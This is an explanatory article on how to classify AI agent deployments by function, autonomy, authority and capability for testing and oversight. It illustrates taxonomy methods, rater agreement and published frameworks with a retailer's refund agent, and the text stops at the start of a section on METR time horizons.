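# Classifying AI agents by what they do, how they operate and where they sit in an organisation

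## What an AI agent is and what classifying one means

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, with some freedom to choose the steps. Today's agents are usually built around a language model, and businesses use them to write code, search for information, answer customers and make payments. Classifying agents means grouping them by a fixed set of properties, so that an agent that can pay out money is tested and supervised differently from one that can only draft a letter.

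Classifying AI agents is hard partly because researchers, companies and lawyers disagree about which systems are agents. Knowing an agent's software is also seldom enough to classify it, because the same agent can be nearly harmless in one job and harmful in another.

### The parts of an agent

Most current agents have five parts:

- The model is a language model: a trained program that takes in text and produces more text. By itself it cannot look up an order or send a payment.
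- The control loop is ordinary software around the model. It gives the model the goal and a record of everything so far, reads the output, carries out whatever action the output calls for, adds the result to the record and goes round again. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* divides each round into stages, among them a reason stage, which selects an action, and an act stage, which executes it.
- Tools are functions that the model can call through the loop, such as an order lookup, an email or a request to a payment system.
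- Memory is whatever the agent keeps from one step to the next, or from one conversation to the next. It has a cost: as *Agentic Systems*, a textbook chapter on agent design, points out, a stored note persists imperfectly and may mislead a later run.
- Permissions are the limits on what the tools may do for this agent: which records it can open, how much money it can send. Google counts both tools and permissions as part of an agent's "action space", and recommends a space just big enough for the task.

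For example, an online retailer might use an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a £32 kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for the money back. The loop passes this message to the model with standing instructions and a list of tools. The model first outputs a call to the order lookup. The loop runs the lookup under the agent's own login and adds the result to the model's input: one kettle, £32, delivered four days ago. The model then calls up the returns policy, which allows refunds on damaged goods but requires evidence, so it emails the customer to request a photograph.

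The photograph may take a day to arrive, and memory lets the agent resume the case then instead of starting again. The model calls the payment tool for a refund of £32, and the payment system checks whether the agent's account has permission to issue that sum. If so, the money goes out, the model writes a confirmation to the customer and the loop ends. Otherwise, the request goes to a member of staff. The retailer can raise or lower that limit without changing the model, so a risk manager can learn little from a description of the model about what the agent could do to the accounts.

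### Model, agent and deployment

An agent is a model plus a loop, tools and usually some memory. One company may sell the same model to thousands of others. A deployment is one agent put to one use in one workflow, with its own permissions, users and supervisors. The provider is the firm that supplies the agent, and the deployer is the firm that uses it and is responsible for that use.

The retailer has three deployments of its refund agent:

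- (a) At the service desk, the agent reads the customer's message, gathers the order details and drafts a refund. A clerk reads the draft and decides whether to send it.
- (b) On the website, the agent issues refunds of up to £50 itself. Larger claims go to a clerk.
- (c) In the returns department, the agent does the same and also negotiates with agents that belong to the retailer's suppliers, for instance over whether a supplier will take back faulty stock and on what terms.

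The model and most of the code are the same in all three. The refund agent's risk therefore depends on its deployment, so the deployment is the thing to classify. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) similarly argues that two systems with much the same architecture can differ in whether they count as agents, depending on how they are implemented and deployed.

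### Fixed workflows and agents that pick their own steps

The retailer could also have automated refunds without an agent. A programmer would write the steps in order: find the purchase, check the date, and pay if it falls within thirty days. In June 2026, the law firm Cahill noted that a reviewer can read the logic of a human-designed decision tree, reproduce its output and trace an error to a rule that a person wrote, whereas an agent given the same instruction twice may act differently each time. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh, Luccioni and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a founding premise of the current generation of agents that programs no longer need to keep to actions a human operator explicitly defined.

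*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a compendium of criteria and measurements, describes an online shop's agent that has three kinds of action for handling a return: confirm that the item has come back, restock it, and refund the customer. On some attempts the agent does all three, and on others it only pays the refund. The order also matters, because if the agent stops halfway, the shop may have paid for goods it never received, or may hold the goods and still owe the money.

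Many real systems fall between a script and an agent. A script can pass one awkward step to an agent and then resume, and an agent can call a tool that is a long fixed script. The useful question is which choices the model makes and which a programmer made beforehand.

### Why definitions disagree

Researchers have long disagreed about what "agent" means. Bent traces the word's use in AI to a 1973 paper on the actor model of computing, and reports that Wooldridge and Jennings, who surveyed the field in 1995, were already worried that the word would become a "noise term". According to *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025), they defined an agent as a computing system in an environment that can act flexibly and autonomously to meet its design objectives.

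Companies now emphasise different things when they define agents. OpenAI, in the wording that Lassiter and Bent collected, defines them as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic focuses on what controls the work, defining agents as systems in which large language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A rigid script that pays refunds overnight fits OpenAI's definition reasonably well but doesn't meet Anthropic's.

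Other authors add conditions, and some of these would change which systems count:

- *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) requires persistence, meaning that the system runs over extended periods and builds up state and experience. An agent that handles one refund and then forgets everything would be doubtful.
- *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026) describes agentic AI as coordinating with multiple agents under a central orchestrator. Deployments (a) and (b) would drop out. Even (c) is questionable, since no one orchestrator governs the retailer's agent and the suppliers' agents.
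- *Mind the Gap* (2026) proposes a consensus definition for legal use that includes "operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails". Read literally, an agent that broke its instructions would stop being an agentic system, which is an odd result for a legal definition, as that is the case a court is most likely to see.
- The ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, writes of small, specialised pieces of software, while *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* has in mind a single general-purpose system.

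Lawyers also use "agent" in an older sense, which *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) compares with the sense used in AI. In Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, a rational agent selects the action that it expects to score best on its performance measure, given what it has perceived and what it already knows. In common law, an agent is a person who, with a principal's assent and under the principal's control, has power to affect the principal's legal relations. A system that selects actions as the textbook describes is not necessarily an agent in law, because the legal definition concerns whom its actions bind.

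The term "agent" may now have a settled meaning among people who build agents with language models. In September 2025 the programmer Simon Willison, who collects definitions of the term on his weblog, wrote that its meaning might finally be agreed widely enough for it to be useful jargon. Agreement seems less likely among regulators and researchers, because the 2026 definitions above still differ widely.

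Lassiter and Bent treat "agenticness" as a matter of degree. They organise their survey around five properties: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (keeping memory, context and intent consistent over time). The scheme comes from Bent's earlier paper, which also sets three minimum requirements. To count as an agent, a system must change its environment in a lasting and measurable way, pursue goals through multi-step planning, and maintain some picture of its environment's state between interactions. Bent excludes static expert systems partly because they do not learn, although learning is not one of the three requirements.

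Michael Bommarito, Jillian Bommarito and Daniel Martin Katz proposed a more mechanical checklist in 2025. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, adopt it and summarise its six properties. The first three make up minimal agency:

- goal: the system pursues an objective
- perception: it receives information from its environment
- action: it can affect that environment

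A system without these is non-agentic. Three more turn minimal agency into an agentic system:

- iteration: it perceives and acts in a repeated cycle
- adaptation: it modifies its behaviour in response to feedback
- termination: it has a defined stopping condition

### Three boundary cases

A thermostat has minimal agency on Bommarito's checklist because it has a goal (such as 20 degrees), perceives the temperature and acts on the boiler. It also iterates, but an ordinary thermostat is not an agentic system, because it does not adapt and never finishes; it goes on measuring after it switches the boiler off. Under Bent's entry test it is not an agent at all, since holding a fixed target by a single rule involves no planning. Bent does treat a robot vacuum cleaner as a modest agent, because it stores a map, plans a route and returns to its charger.

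A chatbot with web search is harder to classify. It has a goal (answer the question) and it perceives (it reads the results), but searching doesn't change the web, so under the checklist it takes no action and is non-agentic. Liu and colleagues adjust the rule for systems to which action does not apply, such as knowledge assistants, which need only a goal and perception to be rated as having minimal agency. Bent regards language models with tools as an edge case that depends on the implementation. The classification should probably depend on whether the software or the model decides on the searches. If the software runs one search for every question, the model has no steps to choose. If the model decides whether to search, reads the results and tries again with better terms, it is choosing actions through a tool, and the system is an agent with very limited powers.

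Suppose a script reads a customer's email, calls a language model once to label the complaint "damaged", "late" or "changed mind", and then pays or refuses by a fixed rule. It has a goal, perception and action, and it stops after its last line, but it does not iterate or adapt. Bent's test excludes it because it does not plan, and Anthropic's definition excludes it too. The software company LangChain, whose definition Bent quotes, calls a system an agent if it "uses an LLM to decide the control flow of an application". The script meets this definition because the model's label determines whether it pays or refuses. It would not meet a definition that requires an agent to have some freedom over its steps.

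However, it pays out real money without supervision, while the chatbot only reads. A company that supervised only "agents" would therefore be supervising the wrong system. Liu and colleagues avoid this mistake in their tool, which records how agentic a system is for the user's information but doesn't use it to calculate risk.

### Dimensions, profiles and tiers

Classifying agents relies mainly on four terms. A dimension is a property used to compare agents, such as autonomy, meaning how far an agent decides and acts without a person's involvement. A level is one step on a dimension. For example, Liu and colleagues distinguish three levels of persistence: no memory, memory within a session, and long-term memory. A profile is a deployment's set of values across all the dimensions. A risk tier is a band, such as low, medium or high, that an organisation assigns to a deployment and that determines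 its controls.

Liu and colleagues score twelve dimensions at three levels each, which allows 3¹² = 531,441 different profiles, then sort those profiles into three tiers. Two deployments in the same tier can therefore have almost nothing in common, and an organisation that records only the tier loses most of the information it would need to choose tests.

Agents can be classified with a list of types or a set of dimensions. A type is a ready-made label such as "coding assistant", which is quick to apply and easy to explain to a board, but one agent can fit several types. Liu and colleagues also list seven types, and the refund agent in deployment (b) fits at least two of them. It is a transaction agent because it makes payments, and a tool-using agent because it calls outside services. Their illustrative scores put a typical transaction agent in the medium tier and a typical tool-using agent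 in the high tier. They give a question-and-answer agent as an example of two types, decision support systems and knowledge assistants, which again fall in different tiers. However, they tell users to score the specific system rather than read the tier off the type. Dimensions avoid the overlap because each deployment gets exactly one value on each, but they take more work and leave more room for two assessors to disagree about a score.

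People were classifying machines this way long before language models. In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation for undersea teleoperation, which Liu and colleagues treat as the first in a series that includes the levels of driving automation. Bent credits Wooldridge and Jennings with the first spectrum for software agents. It ran from a weak notion of agency (autonomy, social ability, responsiveness and initiative) to a stronger one that added human-like properties such as belief and intention.

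### What a classification is for

Organisations classify agents to choose tests, assess risk and set oversight. Lassiter and Bent observe that people apply the word "agent" to a system that calls tools, to one that independently pursues an objective over many steps and to one that changes its behaviour over time, although each needs different tests. Organisations can use the same classification to assess what a deployment could damage, how badly, and whether anyone could undo the damage.

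Oversight covers who watches the agent, which actions need a person's approval, and when someone must step in. Vague labels do harm here too. Lassiter and Bent report a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. They also hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how much it would do, a habit the researchers called "prompt gambling". A clerk has the same problem if they do not know whether the refund agent is about to draft a payment or make one.

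## How to build a classification of agents and test it

Researchers often build classifications from whatever categories seem sensible. *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) reviews 73 computing and business papers that proposed a new taxonomy, or classification system, and classes 24 of them as based on intuition. It offers a step-by-step method instead, which works for AI agents with little change.

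Under one definition, a taxonomy is a set of dimensions, each with two or more possible values. The values on each dimension must be mutually exclusive (no object has two of them) and collectively exhaustive (every object has one).

Values that look mutually exclusive can still overlap. Suppose the retailer sorts its refund deployments by who approves a payment, with the values "a clerk" and "nobody". Deployment (b) has both values, because a clerk approves large refunds and nobody approves small ones. The retailer could fix this by using three values: a clerk approves every payment, a clerk approves only payments above a limit, or nobody approves any.

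### Choosing the purpose

The builder first chooses what Nickerson and colleagues call a meta-characteristic, a broad property from which all the dimensions should follow. The choice depends on who will use the taxonomy and what for. In their example, a classification of computers would cover memory and processor speed for buyers who care about processing power, but the user interface and how many applications can run at once for buyers who care about how they will use the machine. A builder who skips this step may collect many unrelated characteristics and hope that a pattern emerges. Nickerson and colleagues admit that the meta-characteristic sometimes became clear only partway through their own work.

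The retailer wants to decide how to test and supervise its agents, so a reasonable meta-characteristic would be "anything that changes the harm a deployment could do, or the chance that someone stops it in time". This includes the agent's payment limit but excludes its monthly price and chat persona.

A different purpose would produce different classes. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (Malatji, 2025) sorts agents by architecture into reactive, cognitive, hybrid and learning agents to match them to security tasks. Reactive agents, for example, respond quickly to events but may lack the foresight to hunt for threats. These classes could help a security team choose a product, although Malatji has not yet tested the framework in live settings. They would not help the retailer's risk manager, because all three refund deployments have the same architecture.

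### Choosing what to classify

The builder also has to decide whether to classify models, agents, deployments or single actions. The differences in risk between the three refund deployments are one reason to classify deployments, and the one-value rule is another.

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, rated 30 widely used agent products on a five-level scale of autonomy, from L1 (the user directs the work) to L5 (the user only observes). Many products didn't fit on one level:

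- Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ranged from L1 to L4. In its planning mode it is much like a simple chatbot, but with automatic approval switched on it can take several steps without asking.
- ChatGPT was at L1 in ordinary chat and at L3 to L5 in its "deep research" mode.
- HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses build their own agents, was at L1 to L3 while a user designed an agent. It was at L5 once the agent was running on automatic triggers.

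A company that lists "Claude Code" as a single entry in its register can only record a range of ratings for it. An entry such as "Claude Code, used by the payments team with automatic approval off" is much easier to rate.

Single actions are the right unit for setting permissions. Staufer and colleagues found that four of the browser agents ask for approval only at high-risk steps such as payments and logging in. But single actions are too small a unit for a register, because the refund agent might take thousands of actions a day, and the harm can come from a sequence, such as paying a refund and never checking that the goods came back.

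Some deployments will still be mixed. The retailer could split each one in two, or record the highest value that its current settings allow. Staufer and colleagues similarly rated platforms like Breeze by the most capable agent that a user could readily configure. A deployer knows its own settings, so it can rate what it actually runs and update the rating when the settings change.

### Working from cases and from concepts

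Nickerson and colleagues allow the builder to work in two directions:

- From cases to concepts: take some real objects, list how they differ, and group the differences into dimensions. This suits a builder who has plenty of examples but doesn't yet understand the field well.
- From concepts to cases: work out from theory or experience which dimensions should matter, then look for objects that have each value. This suits a builder who understands the field but has few examples.

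The builder can switch direction on each pass. To demonstrate this, Nickerson and colleagues classified mobile phone applications by how people interact with them. They began with voice calls, messaging and mobile TV, which gave them two dimensions: whether the interaction happens in real time, and whether information flows one way or both ways. They then added five more applications, including navigation and stock management, to see what the two dimensions missed. *Taxonomy development in information systems*, an earlier version of the work by Nickerson, Varshney and colleagues, ended with seven dimensions and fifteen values.

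The retailer's first three passes might go like this:

1. Cases. The risk manager compares the three refund deployments and finds two differences: who approves payments, and whether the agent deals with other companies' agents.
2. Concepts. She reasons that a mistake matters more if nobody can undo it, so she adds reversibility, with the values "fully", "partly" and "not at all". A clerk can delete a bad draft. The retailer might recover a mistaken refund, but only with effort. None of the three deployments clearly belongs under "not at all".
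3. Cases again. She considers adding predictability, but all three deployments can vary from run to run, so the dimension would separate nothing. Then she remembers an old script that pays refunds overnight by fixed rules. Once she includes the script, predictability becomes worth recording.

### When to stop

The builder stops when the taxonomy meets conditions chosen at the start. Besides the definition itself, Nickerson and colleagues suggest eight objective conditions, which fall into four groups:

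- Coverage: the builder has examined every object, or a representative sample.
- Stability: on the last pass, the builder added no dimensions or values, and merged or split nothing.
- No duplicates: no dimension, value or combination of values appears twice.
- No empty values: at least one object has each value.

They add five conditions that need judgement. The taxonomy should be concise, distinguish objects well enough to be interesting, cover the field, allow additions, and explain something about the objects rather than describe every detail. They suggest five to nine dimensions as a possible test of conciseness.

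The rule against empty values seems wrong for risk work. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) sorts 88 publications on industrial agents by purpose. These agents use foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as language models. Assisting users was one purpose in 71 of the publications. In the earlier survey of industrial agents that the paper uses as a baseline, none had that purpose. A builder who applied the rule strictly to the older agents would have deleted the category that most of the newer ones needed. The retailer should probably keep "not at all" on its reversibility scale, so that staff can classify the first irreversible deployment.

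Nickerson and colleagues doubt that anyone could define the best taxonomy, and they do not promise one. The only sufficient test of usefulness they can offer is whether other people use the taxonomy, and they concede that this test is circular.

### The World Economic Forum's seven dimensions

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025), written with the consultancy Capgemini and published in November of that year, proposes seven dimensions for companies that adopt agents. Here they are with a plausible profile for each refund deployment:

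| Dimension | What it describes | (a) Drafts for a clerk | (b) Pays up to £50 | (c) Also negotiates with suppliers' agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | The task the agent performs | Draft refunds | Issue refunds | Issue refunds, negotiate returns |
| Role | Breadth of tasks, from specialist to generalist | Specialist | Specialist | Specialist |
| Predictability | Whether the same input always gives the same output | Non-deterministic | Non-deterministic | Non-deterministic |
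| Autonomy | How far the agent can define and pursue objectives, from low to high | Low | Medium | Medium or high |
| Authority | What the agent may do, from read-only access to full administrative control | Low | Medium | Medium or high |
| Use case | The domain in which the agent performs its function | Customer service | Customer service | Customer service and supplier returns |
| Environment | Operating conditions, from simple to complex | Moderate | Moderate | Complex |

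In a simple environment, the agent has complete information, outcomes are predictable and no other actors matter. Deployment (c) has a complex environment, mainly because the suppliers' agents affect the results.

All three deployments have the same role and predictability, so they differ in autonomy, authority and environment. Role and predictability would be more useful to a retailer with a wider mix of systems, for instance when comparing the refund agent with a general office assistant.

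The scheme does not fully meet Nickerson and colleagues' definition. Function and use case are free descriptions rather than lists of values, so strictly there are five dimensions and two text fields. The text fields can also repeat each other. In the Forum's example of a robot vacuum cleaner, the function is indoor navigation and floor cleaning, and the use case is home vacuuming.

The other five have named ends but no cut-offs in between. The Forum rates the vacuum cleaner's autonomy as medium because it operates independently within mapped areas of the home. Another assessor could rate it high on the same facts, since nobody steers the machine.

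Predictability is even harder to classify. The Forum defines a deterministic agent as one that gives identical outputs for the same inputs. It puts the vacuum cleaner in this category because the machine follows specific instructions, but notes that it "may follow unspecified routes". Whether the vacuum cleaner fits the definition depends on whether its output is a clean floor or the route it took.

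A company could fix most of this by defining its own cut-offs. For autonomy, "medium" might mean that the agent completes some cases alone and passes the rest to a person. Each profile should also include a date, because the Forum treats autonomy and authority as design choices that people can adjust, even while the agent is running.

### Why lists of types overlap

The refund agent in deployment (b) fits at least two of the seven types that Liu and colleagues use in their TrustX framework. The full list is:

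- autonomous agents
- coding assistants
- decision support systems
- embedded or physical agents
- knowledge assistants
- tool-using agents
- transaction or commerce agents

The types come from four axes: function, autonomy, operating environment, and authority together with how many systems the agent can reach. They overlap because most describe only one axis. "Coding assistant" describes a function, "autonomous agent" a degree of autonomy, "physical agent" an environment, and "tool-using agent" a kind of reach.

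Claude Code, given as an example of a coding assistant, is also a tool-using agent because it edits files and runs commands. With automatic approval on, it may be an autonomous agent too. A Waymo self-driving car, given as an example of a physical agent, could also reasonably be called autonomous. The "tool-using" category barely distinguishes between agents, because nearly all of them use tools.

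The type an assessor chooses affects the rest of the assessment, because some questions are unavailable for some types and coding assistants get extra questions of their own. Two assessors who choose different types for the same system may therefore fill in different forms.

One fix is to let each agent have several types, as Henkel and colleagues did with industrial purposes. They recorded 230 purposes across 88 publications, or about 2.6 per publication. This satisfies the one-value rule if each purpose becomes a separate yes-or-no dimension. User assistance made up 31% of the purposes recorded but appeared in 81% of the publications, so a reader who confused the two figures would badly misjudge how common it was.

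The other fix is to score each agent directly on each axis. Claude Code then gets "writing software" for function, "edit files and run commands" for authority, and whatever level of autonomy its settings allow. All three descriptions can be true at once, so nobody has to decide whether it is a coding assistant or an autonomous agent.

Profiles are more complicated than types, since a manager can remember seven types but not every possible profile. Nickerson and colleagues note that a taxonomy with few dimensions may not separate its objects, and one with many is hard to understand and apply. The Forum's seven dimensions fall within their suggested range, but the twelve that Liu and colleagues score fall outside it.

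A company with three agents could probably manage with a list of types, as long as someone checks for overlaps. A company with hundreds could score each agent on the dimensions and give short names to recurring profiles, such as "drafts for a clerk". If each name stands for one exact profile, the names cannot overlap.

### What outsiders can find out about agents

A good scheme still needs facts to fill it in. The AI Agent Index gives some idea of how many of them are public.

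Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidate products, which they found by prompting language models with web search, and kept 30. Each product had to meet four criteria for agency, drawn partly from the dimensions that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel proposed for characterising agents:

- autonomy: it can do most of a task independently, though it may need a person for critical decisions
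- goal complexity: given a high-level goal, it can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own
- environmental interaction: it can choose its tools and has write access to a computer
- generality: it can handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks

Each product also needed some sign of wide impact, such as a developer worth at least $1 billion, and had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without software engineering. The final set had 12 chat applications with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms. The retailer's refund agent would not have qualified, because it does one job inside one company. The results therefore describe prominent general-purpose products, and smaller or specialised agents may differ.

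Seven of the authors coded 45 fields for each of the 30 products, or 1,350 in all. Each coder coded the same categories of field for every product, which should make the ratings easier to compare. They relied on public documents and demonstrations, and did not test how the agents behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four products.

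They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%). The gaps were much worse for safety and evaluation, where 135 of 240 fields (56%) were blank. Safety fields were blank most often for enterprise agents (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat applications (44%). For 25 of the 30 products, the developer had disclosed no results from internal safety tests.

A company buying an agent to handle refunds would probably look at enterprise platforms, for which the least information is public. It can fill in some of the profile itself, since it knows which permissions it has granted and who supervises the agent. It can't tell from its own records how the provider tested the product, so it needs to ask before signing the contract.

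The index also distinguishes missing information from missing features. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they could find no public information, "None" when they had confirmed that a feature was absent, and "Not applicable" when the field made no sense for the product. For example, four products run autonomously with no documented way to stop them, but they may have an undocumented stop button. Writing "None" for these products would record a guess as a fact. When assessing risk, it seems sensible to give an unknown the worst plausible value until the provider answers.

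### Checking whether two raters agree

If a deployment's class depends on who assessed it, its controls will too. A company can check for this by having two people rate the same deployments separately. Counting how often they match is a start, but raters who both use one class most of the time will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

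Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two raters assess 100 agents. Each calls 70 of them high-risk, and they agree on 80:

| | Rater B: high-risk | Rater B: not high-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: high-risk | 60 | 10 | 70 |
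| Rater A: not high-risk | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

If the raters had chosen independently at these rates, both would have said "high-risk" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and "not high-risk" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Chance agreement is therefore 58%, and

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

So the raters achieved only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Rater A put 30 agents outside the high-risk class, but Rater B rated 10 of those as high-risk. This means that a third of the agents that avoided strict controls under Rater A's classification would have faced them under Rater B's.

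Two raters can also reach 80% agreement without agreeing on a single lower-risk agent. This happens if each calls 90 of the 100 agents high-risk and 80 of those are the same agents. Chance agreement is now 82%, so kappa is about −0.11. A company that reported only percentage agreement would give 80% in both cases. Kappa can also seem too low when nearly all the agents belong in one class, so it is better to publish the full table of both raters' classifications alongside it. With three ordered tiers, a weighted kappa can count a disagreement between low and high as worse than one between low and medium.

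It is unclear how well assessors agree on risk classes for real agents. The Forum reports no kappa for its dimensions, and Liu and colleagues report none for their scoring rules. Staufer and colleagues report discrepancies in 37 of their 1,350 fields, just under 3%, which they settled by discussion. This low rate is reassuring about the index but weak evidence about risk ratings. They describe a second person reviewing each annotation, which is an easier test than two people coding from scratch. Many of the fields also record simple facts, such as the developer's name, and none records a risk tier.

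A company can measure agreement for itself. Two assessors rate the same sample of deployments from the same documents, without talking to each other. The company then calculates kappa for each dimension, to see which definition needs rewriting. If the assessors agree on authority but not on autonomy, the autonomy levels probably need clearer cut-offs. The assessors should then test the new wording on different deployments, because they may remember what they settled on for the old ones.

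Assessors can agree closely on ratings that are wrong. Two assessors who read the same manual could both record a £50 refund limit that nobody ever switched on. Someone has to test the limit by asking the refund agent for £51 in a test account and checking whether the money goes through.

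## What the agent does: function, breadth, capability and surroundings

An agent's function is the task its deployer uses it for, such as issuing refunds. Its breadth is the range of tasks it handles. Its capability is what it is technically able to do, whether or not it has permission. Its surroundings are everything it deals with while working, including records, customers and other software.

An agent can be narrow and highly capable, or broad and weak. A scale by Morris and colleagues, described in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), rates AlphaGo, which only plays Go, as a "virtuoso" narrow system, meaning that it performs at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The scale rates chatbots such as Bard as "emerging" general systems, which do many things about as well as an unskilled person. A retailer that used such a system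 to handle refunds might find that it translates complaints well but overlooks the thirty-day refund limit.

Capability also differs from permission. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration*, which classifies agents by what their design makes possible, gives the example of an office worker who has full administrator access but does only routine tasks. It warns that nobody can guarantee that permissions and monitoring will keep an agent from using its full capability. So the refund agent in deployment (a), whose drafts a clerk sends, may be as capable as the one in (b). But if the agent in (a) has no payment tool, it is less capable as an agent, even if both use the same model.

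### Recording the function

A verb and an object usually describe a function well enough. For example, "issue refunds" is better than "customer service". Very broad categories, such as Henkel and colleagues' "user assistance", barely distinguish agents from one another.

The function listed in a company's register may also differ from what people use the agent for. The company needs its own logs to check this, because it can't find out from product catalogues. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, for example, does not record how often people use each product for each task.

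Each function's share of an agent's use depends on the unit counted. Suppose the refund agent handles 900 questions about delivery dates and 100 refund claims in a day. Each question takes one tool call and each refund takes five. Refunds are then 10% of conversations, 36% of tool calls (500 of 1,400) and all of the money paid out. A survey could correctly report any of these as "the share of agent use", but a risk manager would probably care most about the money. The register should also include the agent's second function, answering delivery questions, which would be visible in the logs.

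### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. The levels below come from their 2025 preprint. The abstract of the later published version lists the same four dimensions and keeps the idea of agent profiles.

Efficacy is an agent's ability to perceive and change its environment. It depends on how much the agent can change and on whether the environment is simulated, mediated or physical. In a simulated environment, people can often undo what the agent does. In a mediated one, the agent affects the real world only through people. In a physical one, it acts on objects directly.

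| Impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |
| Minor: limited, usually local and temporary | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Intermediate: substantial and lasting | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Comprehensive: close to full control | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Apart from the top row, the score rises by one for each step down or to the right. One odd result is that an agent with complete control of a video game scores E.3, the same as a robot with a minor effect on a real room. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the scores as heuristics and suggest that accounting for speed, scale and reversibility could improve them.

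The columns don't cover both deployments of the refund agent. Deployment (a) is mediated, because a clerk turns the draft into a payment. In deployment (b), money moves without a person's involvement and the agent controls no physical machinery, so none of the columns fits. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have the same difficulty with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that can use tools. They give it E.3 because it works mainly through people but can also affect the world more directly by calling other software. A company that uses agents mostly for office work would probably need a fourth column for direct digital action.

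The other two scales are simpler:

| Level | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No goal, so not an agent | No ability in any domain |
| 1 | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | One goal that needs a more complex sequence of actions | Closely related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Breaks a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Several domains that need different mental abilities |
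| 4 | Balances and orders many subgoals, some of them hard | Most domains of human mental work |
| 5 | Also creates its own goals without limit and interprets vague ones | All human mental tasks |

Here are two of their profiles, leaving out autonomy:

- AlphaGo scores E.1, GC.2 and G.1. It can affect only a game of Go, it has the single goal of winning, and it cannot do anything else.
- A Waymo self-driving car scores E.4, GC.4 and G.2. Its movements affect passengers and other vehicles, it has to balance safety, speed and comfort, and it handles only the tasks involved in driving.

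Both are fairly narrow, but a mistake by the car could kill someone. The scheme doesn't record how well an agent does its job, so AlphaGo scores no higher than 2 on any of these three scales, even though it plays Go at a superhuman level. Generality isn't quite the same as breadth. The model inside the refund agent may be able to work in several domains, but the retailer has given the agent only one job, so its breadth is narrow.

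### ExxonMobil's five capability levels

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that the oil company ExxonMobil uses for its own agents. The framework rates capability from C1 to C5, and the rating sets an upper limit on the autonomy the company may then allow.

| Level | What the agent can do | Comparable role | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
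| C1 | Perceive, or reason at a low level, when called | Tool | Pattern recognition |
| C2 | Reason well enough to help people decide | Adviser | Forecasting, predictive maintenance |
| C3 | Reason, plan and call tools to finish a task that a person has defined | Junior operator | Data analysis, some coding tools |
| C4 | Plan and finish open-ended work from a goal | Senior operator | Advanced coding agents |
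| C5 | Also monitor and adapt, and so run a whole operation | Plant manager | Self-running supply chain |

Zheng and colleagues want the levels to rest on behaviour that outsiders can observe, so that different reviewers reach the same answer. Some boundaries meet this aim better than others:

- C1 and C2. Zheng and colleagues concede that perception shades into reasoning. A vision system that detects an object may also estimate its speed and whether a collision is likely. Their forecasting example separates the levels by method: a time-series model alone is C1, while an agent that also reasons over market sentiment and business knowledge is C2. The two could produce the same forecast, so an assessor would have to inspect the design.
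- C2 and C3. This looks like the easiest boundary to observe, because a log shows whether the agent called tools. However, the C2 forecasting agent calls a tool too, namely the time-series model. A better test is whether the agent can finish the task or only give advice about it.
- C3 and C4. An assessor can state a goal without the steps and see what happens. Asked to "find and fix data gaps", one ExxonMobil system finds the gaps, diagnoses the cause and starts a repair job, so it rates C4. Another system answers engineers' questions about oil wells by sending each question to one specialist agent. It rates C3, with some signs of C4.
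- C4 and C5. A short test can't show whether an agent would run an operation well for months. Zheng and colleagues themselves call it debatable how many systems have reached C5.

The ratings also combine an agent's ability with the limits its designers set. The data system falls short of C5 partly because its designers keep its reasoning chains short, typically three or four steps per component, since language models are less reliable over longer chains. An assessor cannot tell from the system's behaviour how it would perform without this limit.

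The framework rates the whole system rather than its parts. The data system is C4, although each of its components is C3 alone. The refund agent is at least C3 because it looks up the order, requests a photograph and pays the refund. Its rating would be the same whether it made the right decision in 70% of cases or 99%.

### Measuring capability by the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an AI model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's o3 model had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes.

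METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

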